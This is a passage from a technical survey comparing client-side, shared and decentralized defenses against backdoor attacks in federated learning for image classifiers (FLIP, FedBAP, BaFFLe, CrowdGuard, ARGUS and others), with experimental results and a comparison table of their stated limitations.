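FLIP also comes with a guarantee, but it covers a much simpler case than the experiments. The proof assumes a model with a single layer of weights, one honest client and one malicious client. If the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one at every pixel, the model's loss on triggered inputs is at least as high with the defense as without it. For one triggered input $x$, the proof relies on the bound

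$$L' - L \;\ge\; \min_t\,(x\,\Delta W)_t - (x\,\Delta W)_y$$

Here $L$ and $L'$ are the losses without and with the defense, $\Delta W$ is the defense's change to the weights, $(x\,\Delta W)_t$ is the resulting change in the score for class $t$, and $y$ is the attacker's target class. The right-hand side is never positive, because the smallest score change across classes can't exceed the change for the target class. The theorem can therefore show at most that the defense doesn't make the backdoor stronger.

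Zhang, Tao and colleagues say that their theorem guarantees a lower attack success rate (ASR), but this doesn't follow, because the model's confidence in the target class could fall from 99 to 35 percent and still be the highest of the ten classes. Rejecting low-confidence predictions would catch that case on CIFAR-10, where they set the threshold at 40 percent. The theorem also limits how much the loss on clean inputs can rise, but it doesn't show that the limit is low.

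The FLIP paper also tested an attacker who knew the defense and had the same method for reconstructing triggers. The backdoor did no better overall, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a further 11 points. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one adaptive strategy. The paper's main stated limitation is that it considered only fixed patches, leaving reflections, combinations of ordinary features and other changing triggers for future work. Another stated limitation is that this kind of training reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

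### Patching the finished model

*Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024) also has clients reconstruct triggers, but they don't use them until training ends. During every round, honest clients search for small patches that make the model mistake one class of images for another. To save time, they consider only the most promising target for each source class. After the last round, each client fine-tunes the global model on its clean data and correctly labeled patched images. Attackers therefore can't study the repair during training and adjust to it.

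The paper doesn't say whether the server then averages the repaired copies. If it does, malicious clients could still upload poisoned copies; otherwise, every client ends up with a slightly different model.

Molina-Coronado tested the defense on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 40 percent of clients malicious, against model replacement (a greatly enlarged update), a split trigger and Neurotoxin. With non-IID data, the defense reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on MNIST from 99.1 to 6.4 percent for model replacement, from 99.2 to 4.2 percent for the split trigger, and from 83.6 to 0 percent for Neurotoxin. Accuracy fell by about 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, ASR was at most 0.4 percent for every attack, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

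The baselines, all server-side, were MedianKrum, FoolsGold, FLAME, LFighter and RoseAgg. With evenly divided data, LFighter, which clusters updates, stopped every attack completely and did better than patching. With non-IID data, model replacement and the split trigger succeeded against LFighter at least 98 percent of the time. This suggests that patching copes better with uneven data, though the cause is less certain because the non-IID runs also used 20 clients instead of 100.

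The evidence has a few other problems. The conclusion gives ASR values below 3 percent, but the tables include 3.9, 4.2 and 6.4 percent. In one table, all the results for RoseAgg are identical to those for no defense, which suggests a copying error. Molina-Coronado also didn't compare patching with FLIP, which had used much the same idea two years earlier, or test an attacker who knew about the patching. The only limitation the paper discusses for its own method is the computation needed to search many pairs of classes.

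### FedBAP: one patch location for everyone

FedBAP assumes that a trigger's location matters more than its exact appearance. Halfway through training, every client searches for the smallest patch that activates a possible backdoor. The server averages the masks that mark these patches and keeps the pixels with an average of at least 0.5. Each client then creates a pattern for those pixels to change the model's internal representation of the client's images as much as possible. In later rounds, the client trains on images with this pattern and their correct labels, then on clean images.

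As the model learns these altered images, their effect on training declines. Clients report their loss on the images to the server, which increases a scaling factor to keep the effect strong. FedBAP therefore also relies on the server, although the defense happens mainly in local training. The mask average also includes masks from malicious clients, and Yan and colleagues didn't test what happens if those masks are false.

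Their main tests used 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious, with 10 clients chosen per round. The table shows average ASR over the last 20 rounds and accuracy, in percent, on non-IID CIFAR-10. The LP attack concentrates on the layers most important to the backdoor.

| Defense | Fixed patch | LP | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 / 85.8 | 91.3 / 75.0 | 100 / 86.2 |
| FLIP | 4.4 / 86.0 | 8.6 / 74.7 | 100 / 85.8 |
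| FedBAP | 1.6 / 90.0 | 2.3 / 78.6 | 2.4 / 89.3 |

None of the other baselines (Krum, Multi-Krum, FLTrust, RLR and FLAME) matched FedBAP's combination of low attack success rate and high accuracy in these three tests.

FedBAP's higher accuracy probably comes from extra training. Its clients make ten extra passes through their data in each round, compared with two in ordinary training. When Yan and colleagues removed the scaling and used a random pattern, the backdoor still worked 97.9 percent of the time, but accuracy was 88.6 percent. Most of the accuracy gain over plain FedAvg therefore remained even though the defense had failed.

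In the same experiment, FedBAP's protection depended on scaling. The fixed patch succeeded 97.3 percent of the time without scaling, but only 2.3 percent of the time with scaling and a random pattern, so the carefully designed pattern added very little.

Yan and colleagues report that FedBAP kept ASR below 6 percent with up to 40 percent of clients malicious. But they raised the scaling step from 1 to 1.5 for LP and to 3 for A3FL because these attacks are more sophisticated. With 40 percent malicious clients and A3FL, the backdoor came back at steps below 3, and a step of 4 noticeably reduced accuracy. A real operator wouldn't know which attack to tune for. Yan and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knew about FedBAP.

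### Ordinary training settings

Every client trains with a learning rate, a batch size and a number of passes through its data, whether or not it runs a defense. Lachnit and Karame argue that researchers have paid too little attention to these settings. In 15 papers on attacks, malicious clients made from 1 to 15 passes per round, while honest clients almost always made 2.

Their starting point is a simple model of one round, in which a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious:

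$$w_t = w_{t-1} - (1-\alpha)\,\eta\,\nabla F_b - \alpha\,\beta\,\eta\,\nabla F_m$$

Honest clients train with learning rate $\eta$ to reduce the loss $F_b$, while malicious clients train with rate $\beta\eta$ to reduce $F_m$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of clients is malicious and the two gradients have the same length but opposite directions, the average update moves in the attacker's direction when $\alpha\beta > 1-\alpha$. With 10 percent of clients malicious, the attacker's learning rate would have to be more than nine times the honest one. In calculations with a small model, raising the attacker's rate had diminishing returns, so a suitable honest rate limited what the attacker could gain.

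Lachnit and Karame then trained image classifiers on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious and 10 chosen per round. They used A3FL and three other attacks. Chameleon makes poisoned images resemble the target class inside the model, DarkFed needs no data from the real task, and FCBA trains on combinations of pieces of a trigger. The table shows the drop in the highest ASR across all tested attacker settings, in percentage points, after each change to the honest clients' settings.

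| Change by honest clients | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 4 | 52 | 41 | 32 |
| Passes per round, 2 to 20 | 13 | 62 | 35 | 27 |
| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 4 | 24 | 67 | Unstable |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6 | 18 | 10 | 27 |

Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, had only a small effect during the attack but shortened the backdoor's lifespan by 62 to 100 percent. Momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next, reduced accuracy by up to 25 points at its highest value. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same accuracy as 0.05 and was much safer. In a regression across all these runs, the honest clients' training settings explained less than a fifth of the variation in ASR and lifespan.

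Lachnit and Karame searched over combinations of settings and recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that falls by 0.1 percent per round, 10 passes, a batch size of 32, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Because the server broadcasts the honest settings, they tested these values against attackers who knew them and tuned their own in response. One attacker tuned each setting separately, and a stronger one searched for the best combination.

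With no other defense, the new settings cut the lifespan of A3FL from at least 1,000 rounds, when tracking stopped, to 14. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with the original settings during the attack and about the same afterward. But average ASR during the attack fell only from 95.6 to about 85 percent. The new settings therefore remove the backdoor quickly after the attacker leaves but hardly protect anyone using the model before then, and a malicious hospital that takes part in every round might never leave.

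The recommended settings worked better against Chameleon. Its ASR fell from 72.3 to 12.3 percent, close to the 10 percent that a clean model would score on this measure, while accuracy fell by 4.2 points. A low ASR can also mean that the attack has ruined the model, as happened with FCBA. With the recommended settings, the stronger attacker and no server-side defense, FCBA's ASR was only 3.4 percent, but the model's accuracy was 11.6 percent, barely better than guessing. When the server also ran FoolsGold, accuracy was 85.2 percent and ASR was 23.5 percent, down from 39.4 percent with the original settings.

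Some combinations got worse. With Krum on the server, A3FL's attack success rate rose from 15.7 to 57.4 percent, and accuracy fell from 73.8 to 55.2 percent. The original runs used the attack paper's settings for both the honest clients and the attacker, so the difference reflects both new honest-client settings and a better-tuned attacker, and it's hard to say which had the larger effect.

Lachnit and Karame also say that their settings add little or no computation because the model reached 80 percent accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. Fewer rounds reduce communication, but each round now involves 10 passes through the data instead of 2. A client selected in every round would therefore do 3.3 times as much local training (1,640 passes instead of 494).

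They tested only image classification and acknowledge that the best values may differ elsewhere. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered FCBA's highest ASR by 19.5 points but also lowered accuracy by up to 20.8 points.

### Honest clients, computing power and triggers

All these defenses need enough honest clients in each round to carry out the prescribed training. In the earlier example of a single weight whose displacement halves with every honest step, less than 10 percent of the displacement remains after four rounds if all ten clients in each round correct it. If only six do and the other four leave it unchanged, each round removes 30 percent, and reaching that level takes seven rounds. If attackers also add 0.2 to the displacement in every round, it never disappears and settles at about 0.67 with six clients correcting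 it, or 0.44 with nine.

Honest clients may also fail to run the defense, for example because their phones are slow or have outdated software, but the experiments with FLIP, patching and FedBAP assume that every honest client runs it. Letting clients choose their own settings can keep the model from training. When Lachnit and Karame let each client pick its ordinary settings at random, the model failed to train in four of six tests.

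Some methods are poorly suited to phones because of when clients must take part. FL-WBC only needs the clients already chosen for a round. FLIP saves time by reusing stored results, but a phone in a network of millions may never be chosen again. FedBAP is the most demanding because it requires all clients to search for masks at the same point in training.

That search also takes a lot of computation. In Yan and colleagues' settings, a client makes 100 passes through its data for each possible target class, or 1,000 passes for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training takes two passes per round, and an average client takes part in 20 of the 200 rounds, for a total of 40 passes. On CIFAR-10, the mask search therefore requires roughly 25 times as much computation as all of the client's ordinary training. This may be acceptable for a hospital with a good server, but it would be difficult on a phone.

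Methods that reconstruct triggers also need to be able to represent the trigger. A small mask can represent a sticker in the corner of an image, but not a semantic trigger such as a car being green. Results vary even among patches. In Yan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLIP nearly eliminated the backdoor from a fixed patch but had no effect on A3FL's optimized trigger. FL-WBC and better training settings don't require clients to guess the trigger, so they could in principle also help against semantic triggers.

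## Defenses shared between clients and server, and systems without a server

In a shared defense, the server acts on checks or measurements that clients make on their private data. Such a defense doesn't fit well in a table with one column for the server and one for the clients. The table also leaves out the main new risk, that malicious clients can lie in their reports.

### BaFFLe: clients vote on the new model

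Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, add a vote to each round of training:

1. The server picks validating clients at random (ten in the experiments) and sends them the new global model and about 20 recently accepted ones.
2. Each validator runs all these models on its own labeled data. For every class, it measures how often the model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly puts other examples there.
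3. The validator calculates how much these error rates changed from each model to the next. If the latest change is an outlier, it votes to reject the new model.
4. If at least $q$ validators vote to reject, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

Suppose a validator has 50 pictures of cars, and the last four accepted models got 6, 5, 6 and 5 of them wrong. If the new model gets 14 wrong, the jump of 9 stands out against earlier changes of 1.

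The server doesn't need any data, but it can also vote if it has some. The main burden is downloading the model history, which is about 200 megabytes per validator at 10 megabytes per model. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to cut this to about 20 megabytes. A client that participates frequently needs to download only the newest models, but a phone would usually have to download the whole history.

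In BaFFLe's main test on CIFAR-10, the attacker tried to make the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. With a history of 20 models, the clients' votes caught every poisoned update and rejected 2 to 3 percent of clean ones. A server voting alone on its own data rejected 11 to 19 percent of clean updates. On handwritten characters, lengthening the history from 10 models to 20 took BaFFLe from missing every attack to missing none. Each CIFAR-10 run had only three poisoned rounds, so that result is based on few attacks.

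No validator in these experiments held any of the attacker's backdoor images. BaFFLe therefore relies on the backdoor also changing the model's mistakes on ordinary inputs, and validators cannot detect an attack that leaves those predictions unchanged. The handwriting attack was easy to detect because it made the model misread a whole class of characters. In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who also trains the poisoned model to stay close to a normal one, and the backdoor worked 80 percent of the time. They were promoting a rival defense, but the result is consistent with BaFFLe's reliance on changes in ordinary predictions.

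BaFFLe also needs a history to compare with before it can start. Early in training, honest updates change the error rates so much that validators would often reject them, so Andreina and colleagues switched the defense on after about 500 rounds. They found that backdoors planted before then mostly faded quickly. Rejecting a round also discards the work of every honest client in it.

### One vote with three liars

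Malicious validators can vote to accept a poisoned model or to reject a clean one. Suppose $f$ validators lie, $a$ honest validators wrongly reject a clean model, and $d$ honest validators recognize a poisoned one. The threshold works in both cases if

$$f + a < q \le d$$

If three of ten validators lie and the seven honest ones never make mistakes, any threshold from 4 to 7 works. The table shows what happens when the honest validators are less reliable.

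| New model | Honest votes to reject | Liars' votes to reject | Total | Result if $q=4$ | Result if $q=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no false alarms | 0 | 3 | 3 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Clean, one false alarm | 1 | 3 | 4 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Poisoned, all seven notice | 7 | 0 | 7 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Poisoned, four notice | 4 | 0 | 4 | Rejected | Accepted |

Andreina and colleagues recommend a threshold of 5 to 7, which is inconsistent with their estimate that ten validators can tolerate three liars even if 40 to 50 percent of honest validators misjudge the model. If 40 percent of the seven honest validators miss the attack, only about four notice it, so the threshold would have to be 4. The three liars could then block a clean model if one honest validator raised a false alarm. If half miss the attack, no threshold works reliably. The estimate comes from a formula that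 ignores false alarms, and the attacks in the experiments came from a single client.

Honest mistakes are common enough to matter. When the attacker knew how the check worked, up to half of the validators missed the attack. The server also picks validators at random, so more than three validators may lie in some rounds.

### CrowdGuard: clients inspect one another's models

BaFFLe tests only the combined model, so it can't identify who poisoned that model. In CrowdGuard, clients inspect every individual model. This would normally be a serious privacy problem because a model can reveal information about its training data, so CrowdGuard uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Other machines can check which program an enclave is running before sending it anything.

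Each client sends its encrypted model to an enclave on the server, which passes all the models on to enclaves on the clients. There, the validator's data goes through every model, and the program records the output of every layer, because a backdoor may change the inner layers even when the final answers on ordinary inputs stay the same. It then measures how far each model's outputs are from the global model's and compares that distance with the one for the validator's own model:

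$$h = \operatorname{sgn}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2, \qquad r = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{own}}}$$

If the validator's own model is at a distance of 0.20 and another is at 0.22, $r$ is 1.1 and $h$ is 0.01. A model at 0.50 has an $h$ of 2.25, so squaring makes the large difference stand out. The program combines these values across layers and classes, then uses statistical tests to check whether the models spread evenly around the median. If they don't, it splits them into two clusters, removes the smaller one, and tests again. The validator then votes on each model.

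An enclave prevents a malicious client from changing the program, but the client can still distort its votes by feeding the program false data. Rieger and colleagues therefore have the server split the clients' lists of votes into two clusters, keep the larger one, and use the most common list in that cluster.

Suppose 9 of 20 clients are malicious and vote to accept every model. Under simple majority voting, if one of the 11 honest clients fails to recognize a poisoned model, only 10 clients vote to reject it and the server accepts it. The two-step method still rejects it, because the server first discards the nine dishonest lists and then follows the ten honest clients who agree. In a test with this many malicious clients, majority voting accepted one or two of the nine poisoned models when one or two honest clients made mistakes, while the two-step method rejected all nine.

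The second step requires honest clients to agree exactly. In a round with 100 models, if honest validators each had an independent 3 percent chance of misjudging any given model, only about 5 percent of them would submit a perfect list. A coordinated minority submitting identical lists could then have the most common list.

In nearly all the tests, CrowdGuard removed every poisoned model and kept every honest one, even when each client had images of only one class. The exception was the first round, when the model's weights were random and CrowdGuard accepted every model, but the attack still failed to implant the backdoor. These are strong results, though the main comparison with other defenses covers a single round, and the tests didn't include optimized triggers.

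CrowdGuard suits hospitals much better than phones. It needs enclaves on the server and on every validating client, and Rieger and colleagues assume that nobody can extract data from these enclaves. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average in an enclave, compared with 12.8 seconds on an unprotected graphics processor. Downloads also grow with the number of participants, so if 1,000 phones took part in a round, each would have to inspect 1,000 models. The server could use only some clients as validators, but most of the validators could then be malicious even if most clients were honest.

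### Distributed pruning: clients rank neurons

BaFFLe and CrowdGuard try to keep poisoned updates out. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, prune the model after training instead. Clients measure how active each neuron is on their own data, and the server combines their reports in one of two ways:

- In a ranking vote, each client ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer from least to most active, and the server averages the rankings.
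- In a majority vote, the server names a percentage to prune, and each client marks every neuron as "keep" or "prune".

The server stops pruning when accuracy on a small validation dataset drops too far. If it has no such dataset, it sends the pruning order to the clients, who report the model's accuracy at different stages of pruning. Pruning takes one extra round of communication, or two without validation data. The majority vote may take more, because the server may have to try several percentages. The messages are tiny compared with BaFFLe's history of models.

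A malicious client can protect a backdoor neuron from pruning by reporting that it is very active. Suppose nine honest clients rank a neuron 10th in the pruning order and one malicious client ranks it 50th. Its average rank is 14, so it moves about four places later in the order. In a majority vote, nine of the ten clients still vote to prune it. Wu and colleagues therefore expect the majority vote to be harder to manipulate if most clients are honest.

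Attackers often don't need to lie, because pruning alone fails against many backdoors. In 18 attacks on handwritten digits, each with a different pair of original and target digits, the ranking vote brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10 percent in 5 cases, and the majority vote did so in 7. With the ranking vote, the ASR fell to 0.1 percent for a backdoor that turned 9s into 2s but was still 99.9 percent for one that turned 9s into 5s. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to backdoors that use the same neurons as the ordinary task.

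They therefore added a step that runs entirely on the server and sets unusually large positive or negative weights to zero. On Fashion-MNIST, pruning and this step together cut the average ASR from 99.7 to 1.9 percent, but accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. When the clients also trained the pruned model a little longer, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, with an ASR of 6.4 percent. Attackers take part in this extra training and partly restore the backdoor, so the server has to remove extreme weights afterwards.

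### Learning without a server

In decentralized learning, clients send their models directly to one another. Each client has a fixed set of neighbors. In every round it trains its own model, receives its neighbors' models, and mixes them:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\,w_i + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\big(\{w_j : j \in N_i\}\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the client's own model after training, $N_i$ is its set of neighbors, and AGG is any aggregation rule. With $\alpha=0.5$ and plain averaging, each of ten neighbors gets 5 percent of the weight. In a ring, each client has only two neighbors, and each neighbor gets 25 percent.

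In a system without a server, every participant does both jobs, so the distinction between server and client disappears. Krum, for example, runs on each client and compares only the models from that client's neighbors. The other questions used to classify a defense still apply. FLTrust could in principle run on each client, but every client would need clean data that represents the whole task.

A backdoor can spread well beyond the attacker's neighbors. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) trained 16 clients on CIFAR-10, each with three neighbors, with one attacker and no defense. The ASR rose above 80 percent for the attacker's neighbors and reached an average of about 60 percent across all honest clients. Even when clients rejected 75 percent of the malicious updates, the average was 34 percent. After the attacker stopped, the ASR fell by only 30 percentage points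 in 80 rounds.

### BackDFL: server defenses on every client

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compared 13 defenses in systems without a server. Eight were originally for systems with a server, and five were for decentralized learning. The default setup had 20 clients with 10 neighbors each, and 15 percent of the clients were malicious. The comparison excluded defenses that need a shared clean dataset or change local training, so it provides no evidence about client-side hardening.

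The table shows ASR in percent on non-IID data. IBA is an optimized-trigger attack, like A3FL. BALANCE was designed for decentralized learning and accepts a neighbor's model only if it is close enough to the client's own. ABALANCE, Bouchiha and colleagues' version of BALANCE, adjusts the distance limit as training goes on.

| Defense | CIFAR-10: Neurotoxin | CIFAR-10: A3FL | CIFAR-10: IBA | GTSRB: Neurotoxin | GTSRB: A3FL | GTSRB: IBA |
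|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 20.5 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 85.1 | 84.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.1 | 41.7 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 66.4 |
| FLAME | 23.9 | 43.6 | 88.2 | 6.4 | 36.4 | 67.9 |
| DeepSight | 22.3 | 38.6 | 78.2 | 27.7 | 77.4 | 55.4 |
| BALANCE | 55.3 | 50.4 | 85.7 | 51.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| ABALANCE | 48.5 | 48.6 | 91.2 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 37.0 |

On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded at least 67 percent of the time against each of the 13 defenses, even when the data was evenly distributed. Uneven data made some defenses much less effective. On traffic signs, Multi-Krum held the success rate of all three attacks to 6 percent or less when the data was evenly distributed, compared with 77 to 85 percent for the uneven data in the table.

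Bouchiha and colleagues say server defenses do badly here because each client sees too few models to judge reliably what is normal, and because the client's own model, which it uses for comparison, gradually picks up the backdoor. Fixed neighborhoods add to the problem. If 3 of 20 clients are attackers and neighbors are chosen at random, about 2 of the 17 honest clients would have all three attackers as neighbors. Their neighborhoods would be 30 percent malicious in every round, whereas a server that samples clients at random gets a new mix each time.

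The reported ASR is for the worst-affected honest client, which makes decentralized systems look somewhat worse than a system with a single global model. But this probably doesn't explain the largest differences. On smartphone motion-sensor data, with a filter called SPP in place, the Neurotoxin attack succeeded roughly 20 percent of the time in the system with a server and almost every time in the system without a server.

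The network's shape also affects how well the attack works. With no defense, the highest ASR on the motion data ranged from 65 percent in a network of 50 clients with 10 neighbors each to 98 percent in a ring. Only ABALANCE and UBAR, which filters neighbors' models by their distance and their loss on local data, suppressed the backdoor in all six networks tested. These tests used one of the easiest combinations of task and attack in the benchmark.

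### ARGUS: neighbors compare the triggers they find

Biswas and colleagues argue that BaFFLe and CrowdGuard can't simply move to a decentralized system, because both need a server to organize the vote. Their own defense, ARGUS, relies on several neighbors receiving the same model from an attacker. Each client searches every model it receives for a small patch that makes the model choose a particular class, much as in FLIP. If the client finds a patch that works more than half the time, it asks the sender's other neighbors what they found. The client rejects the model if at least $\kappa$ of them recovered a similar patch.

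Comparing patches is necessary because uneven data causes many false alarms. A model from a client with mostly cat pictures may lean toward "cat" without any backdoor. In that case, neighbors with different data tend to find random-looking patches that don't match, whereas a real trigger leads them to roughly the same place in the image. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, clients that relied only on their own searches rejected 82 percent of all updates, and accuracy was 13 points lower than with a perfect filter. Comparing patches reduced rejections to 14 percent.

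The main tests used 16 clients with three neighbors each, two attackers, and $\kappa=1$. The table shows average ASR followed by accuracy, both in percent. The perfect filter is given the attackers' identities.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, very uneven | Handwritten characters | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 / 35.3 | 99.8 / 69.4 | 46.9 / 28.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.8 / 41.5 | 0.0 / 73.2 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
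| ARGUS | 6.9 / 45.6 | 0.0 / 72.8 | 0.0 / 43.3 |
| Perfect filter | 0.1 / 48.4 | 0.0 / 73.5 | 0.0 / 48.2 |

Multi-Krum does better here than in BackDFL, partly because these attackers ignored their neighbors' models to preserve the backdoor, so their models drifted away from the rest. This made them easy to detect by distance.

Malicious clients can protect another attacker by reporting that they found nothing, or frame an honest client by sending a false patch. If an attacker has three neighbors and one of them is also malicious, the two honest neighbors can still confirm each other's findings. If two are malicious, the remaining honest neighbor has nobody to confirm what it found and accepts the poisoned model. ARGUS therefore assumes that every client has at least $\kappa+1$ honest neighbors. In a test that broke this assumption for one client, that client's ASR was 15.8 percent, against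 an average of 5.4 percent.

Raising $\kappa$ makes framing harder but also makes real backdoors harder to confirm. With eight fully connected clients, four of them malicious, and $\kappa=3$, ARGUS caught only 16 percent of poisoned updates, and the ASR was 26 percent.

Like FLIP, ARGUS doesn't cover semantic triggers, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it against several patch shapes and positions, but not against IBA or A3FL, the two strongest attacks in BackDFL's main comparison.

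## How to build the comparison table and read stated limitations

A comparison table lets an engineer quickly rule out defenses that a system can't run, such as one that needs clean data the server doesn't have. It is much less useful for choosing among the rest, because every paper uses its own tests and reports different limitations.

The table below covers the main defenses from the last four sections. In the fifth column, "under half" is an assumption the design relies on, while "tested" only gives a share from an experiment. The last column lists limitations or conditions that the designers report, except those marked with a dagger, which follow from the design.

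| Defense | Side | Method | Must see or hold | Share of attackers | Stated limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Server | Keeps updates close to others | Single updates; a limit on attackers | Up to 3 of 10 | Noise can hide attackers late in training |
| FoolsGold | Server | Down-weights similar clients | Single updates and their totals | Any, if honest clients cover every class | Misses a lone attacker |
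| FLAME | Server | Clusters, clips, adds noise | Single updates | Under half | Proof covers only linear models |
| AlignIns | Server | Checks directions and signs | Single updates | Under half | Honest clients must mostly agree† |
| FLTrust | Server | Compares with a clean update | Single updates; about 100 clean examples | Any | Clean data must resemble clients' data |
| DeepSight | Server | Infers training data, clusters, clips | Single updates | Under half | Filter misses weak backdoors |
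| BackdoorIndicator | Server | Plants a harmless backdoor and checks for it | Single models; unrelated images | Judges each model alone | Triggered inputs must look unusual† |
| FLDetector | Server | Predicts each client's next update | Several rounds of single updates | Tested at 28% | Clients must return often† |
| AGSD | Server | Picks a cluster, tracks trust | Single updates; about 50 images | Tested at 85% | Fails on very uneven data; slow |
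| Clipping, weak differential privacy | Server | Limits length, adds noise | Single updates, or proofs of their length | Tested with 1 of 30 per round | No method for choosing the settings |
| Median, trimmed mean | Server | Takes middle values | Single updates | Under half | Proofs assume similar client data |
| RFA | Server | Geometric median | Three secure sums per round | Under half of total weight | Clients must report distances honestly |
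| RLR | Server | Reverses weights that lack agreement | Signs and average of updates | Tested at 10% and 40% | Threshold hard to set; slower training |
| CRFL | Server | Clips and adds noise to the model, then votes | Combined model | Each attacker weakens the guarantee | Hard to calculate for neural networks |
| Fine-tuning | Server | Retrains on clean data | Clean data, 1 to 4% of the total | Tested with 1 of 20 | Needs a filter or bound as well |
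| Unlearning, FedRecover | Server | Removes known attackers' influence | Attackers' identities; past updates | Any, if all are known† | Misses unknown attackers† |
| FL-WBC, LeadFL | Client | Adds noise or a penalty in training | Nothing extra | Needs enough honest clients† | Can't outpace heavy continuing attacks† |
| FLIP | Client | Trains against reconstructed triggers | Clients' own data | Tested with 4 of 10 per round | Covers only fixed patches; lowers accuracy |
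| Client-side patching | Client | Repairs the finished model | Clients' own data | Tested at 40% | Slow search over pairs of classes |
| FedBAP | Client, with server help | Trains against one patch location | Masks from all clients | Tested up to 40% | Stronger attacks need other settings |
| Training settings | Client | Higher learning rate, more passes | Nothing extra | Tested at 10% | Best values may differ by task |
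| BaFFLe | Shared | Clients vote on the new model | Past models; clients' labeled data | About 3 of 10 validators | Unreliable early in training |
| CrowdGuard | Shared | Clients inspect models in enclaves | Single models; secure hardware | Under half | Enclaves must not leak data |
| Distributed pruning | Shared | Clients rank neurons, server removes them | Clients' activity reports | Needs mostly honest reports | Misses backdoors in neurons the task uses |
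| ARGUS | Every client | Neighbors compare triggers | Neighbors' models | Enough honest neighbors for each client | Doesn't cover semantic triggers |

### Filling in a row

A paper's threat model usually includes the assumed share of attackers. Limitations are harder to find. The FLAME, DeepSight and RLR papers have no limitations section in their main text, so a reader has to collect limitations from the proofs, experiments and appendices.

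*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) mentions one limitation in its conclusion, which leaves a version that works with secure aggregation to future work. A more informative limitation appears in the middle of the experiments. When only 5 percent of the attackers' training data was poisoned, the filter missed every poisoned update, and at 8 or 10 percent it missed 6 of 25. The attack still failed because DeepSight also clips updates, so the table lists missing weak backdoors as a limitation of the filter, not of DeepSight as a whole.

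Limitations reported in a rival's paper need checking. In their 2023 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write that BaFFLe requires trigger data and doesn't work with non-IID data and few clients. The paper on FLAME, a competing defense from a different Nguyen and colleagues, had already made nearly the same two criticisms. But in BaFFLe's own tests, its validators caught attacks without any trigger data. Rieger and colleagues more accurately say that validators can detect a backdoor only if they have triggered examples or the backdoor noticeably changes the model's ordinary behavior.

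### Kinds of limitation

Limitations are easier to compare after sorting them by what they would mean for a real system.

| Kind | Question to ask | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Does the server need to see each client's update? | Krum, FLAME |
| Clean data | Does the server need its own examples? | FLTrust, fine-tuning |
| Data distribution | Must clients' data be similar, or different? | Krum, FoolsGold |
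| Share of attackers | How many can there be before the defense fails? | Median, BaFFLe |
| Cost | How much extra computing, storage or communication? | FedBAP, FedRecover |
| Lost accuracy | How much worse does the model do on ordinary inputs? | RLR, CRFL |
| Harm to unusual honest clients | Whose contributions does the defense discard? | Krum, FLAME |

Visibility and clean data are the best criteria to check first, because the answer is usually yes or no and doesn't depend on experiments. The other criteria are matters of degree.

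Defenses can have opposite requirements for data distribution. Krum needs honest clients to be fairly similar, while FoolsGold works better when they differ. Rieger and colleagues point out that simple household devices produce network traffic that varies little, so honest clients resemble one another, which FoolsGold penalizes. A column that records only whether a defense works with non-IID data would make FoolsGold look suitable for more systems than it is.

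The share of malicious clients matters most where one attacker can register many clients. According to *FLDetector* (2022), the main weakness of earlier robust aggregation methods is that in practice they withstand only a small number of malicious clients.

Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that a server can check local models one by one when there are few clients, but that this becomes impractical as the number of clients grows. They consider running the models, as DeepSight and BaFFLe do, computationally demanding in itself.

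The comparison of lost accuracy should include a test with no attack, since a deployed defense may run for years without being attacked. In such a test on network traffic, Rieger and colleagues found that accuracy with Krum stopped improving at 60 percent because Krum always chose a model that represented the majority of clients. Training with DeepSight was slightly slower at first but soon did about as well as training with no defense.

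Average accuracy can hide harm to unusual clients. If 5 percent of clients have unusual data and the model's accuracy for them drops from 85 to 45 percent, overall accuracy drops by only two points.

Overall accuracy can hide how many honest clients a defense rejects, as it probably did in DeepSight's word-prediction test. The test had 100 clients per round, 10 of them malicious, and included FLGuard, an earlier version of FLAME. FLGuard rejected every poisoned update, but only 20.4 percent of the updates it rejected were poisoned, so it rejected 49 clients, 39 of them honest. This fits FLAME's clustering rule, which keeps a group of at least 51 of the 100 clients and rejects the rest. The model's accuracy was 21.7 percent, compared with 22.6 percent without an attack, even though the server rejected 43 percent of the honest clients.

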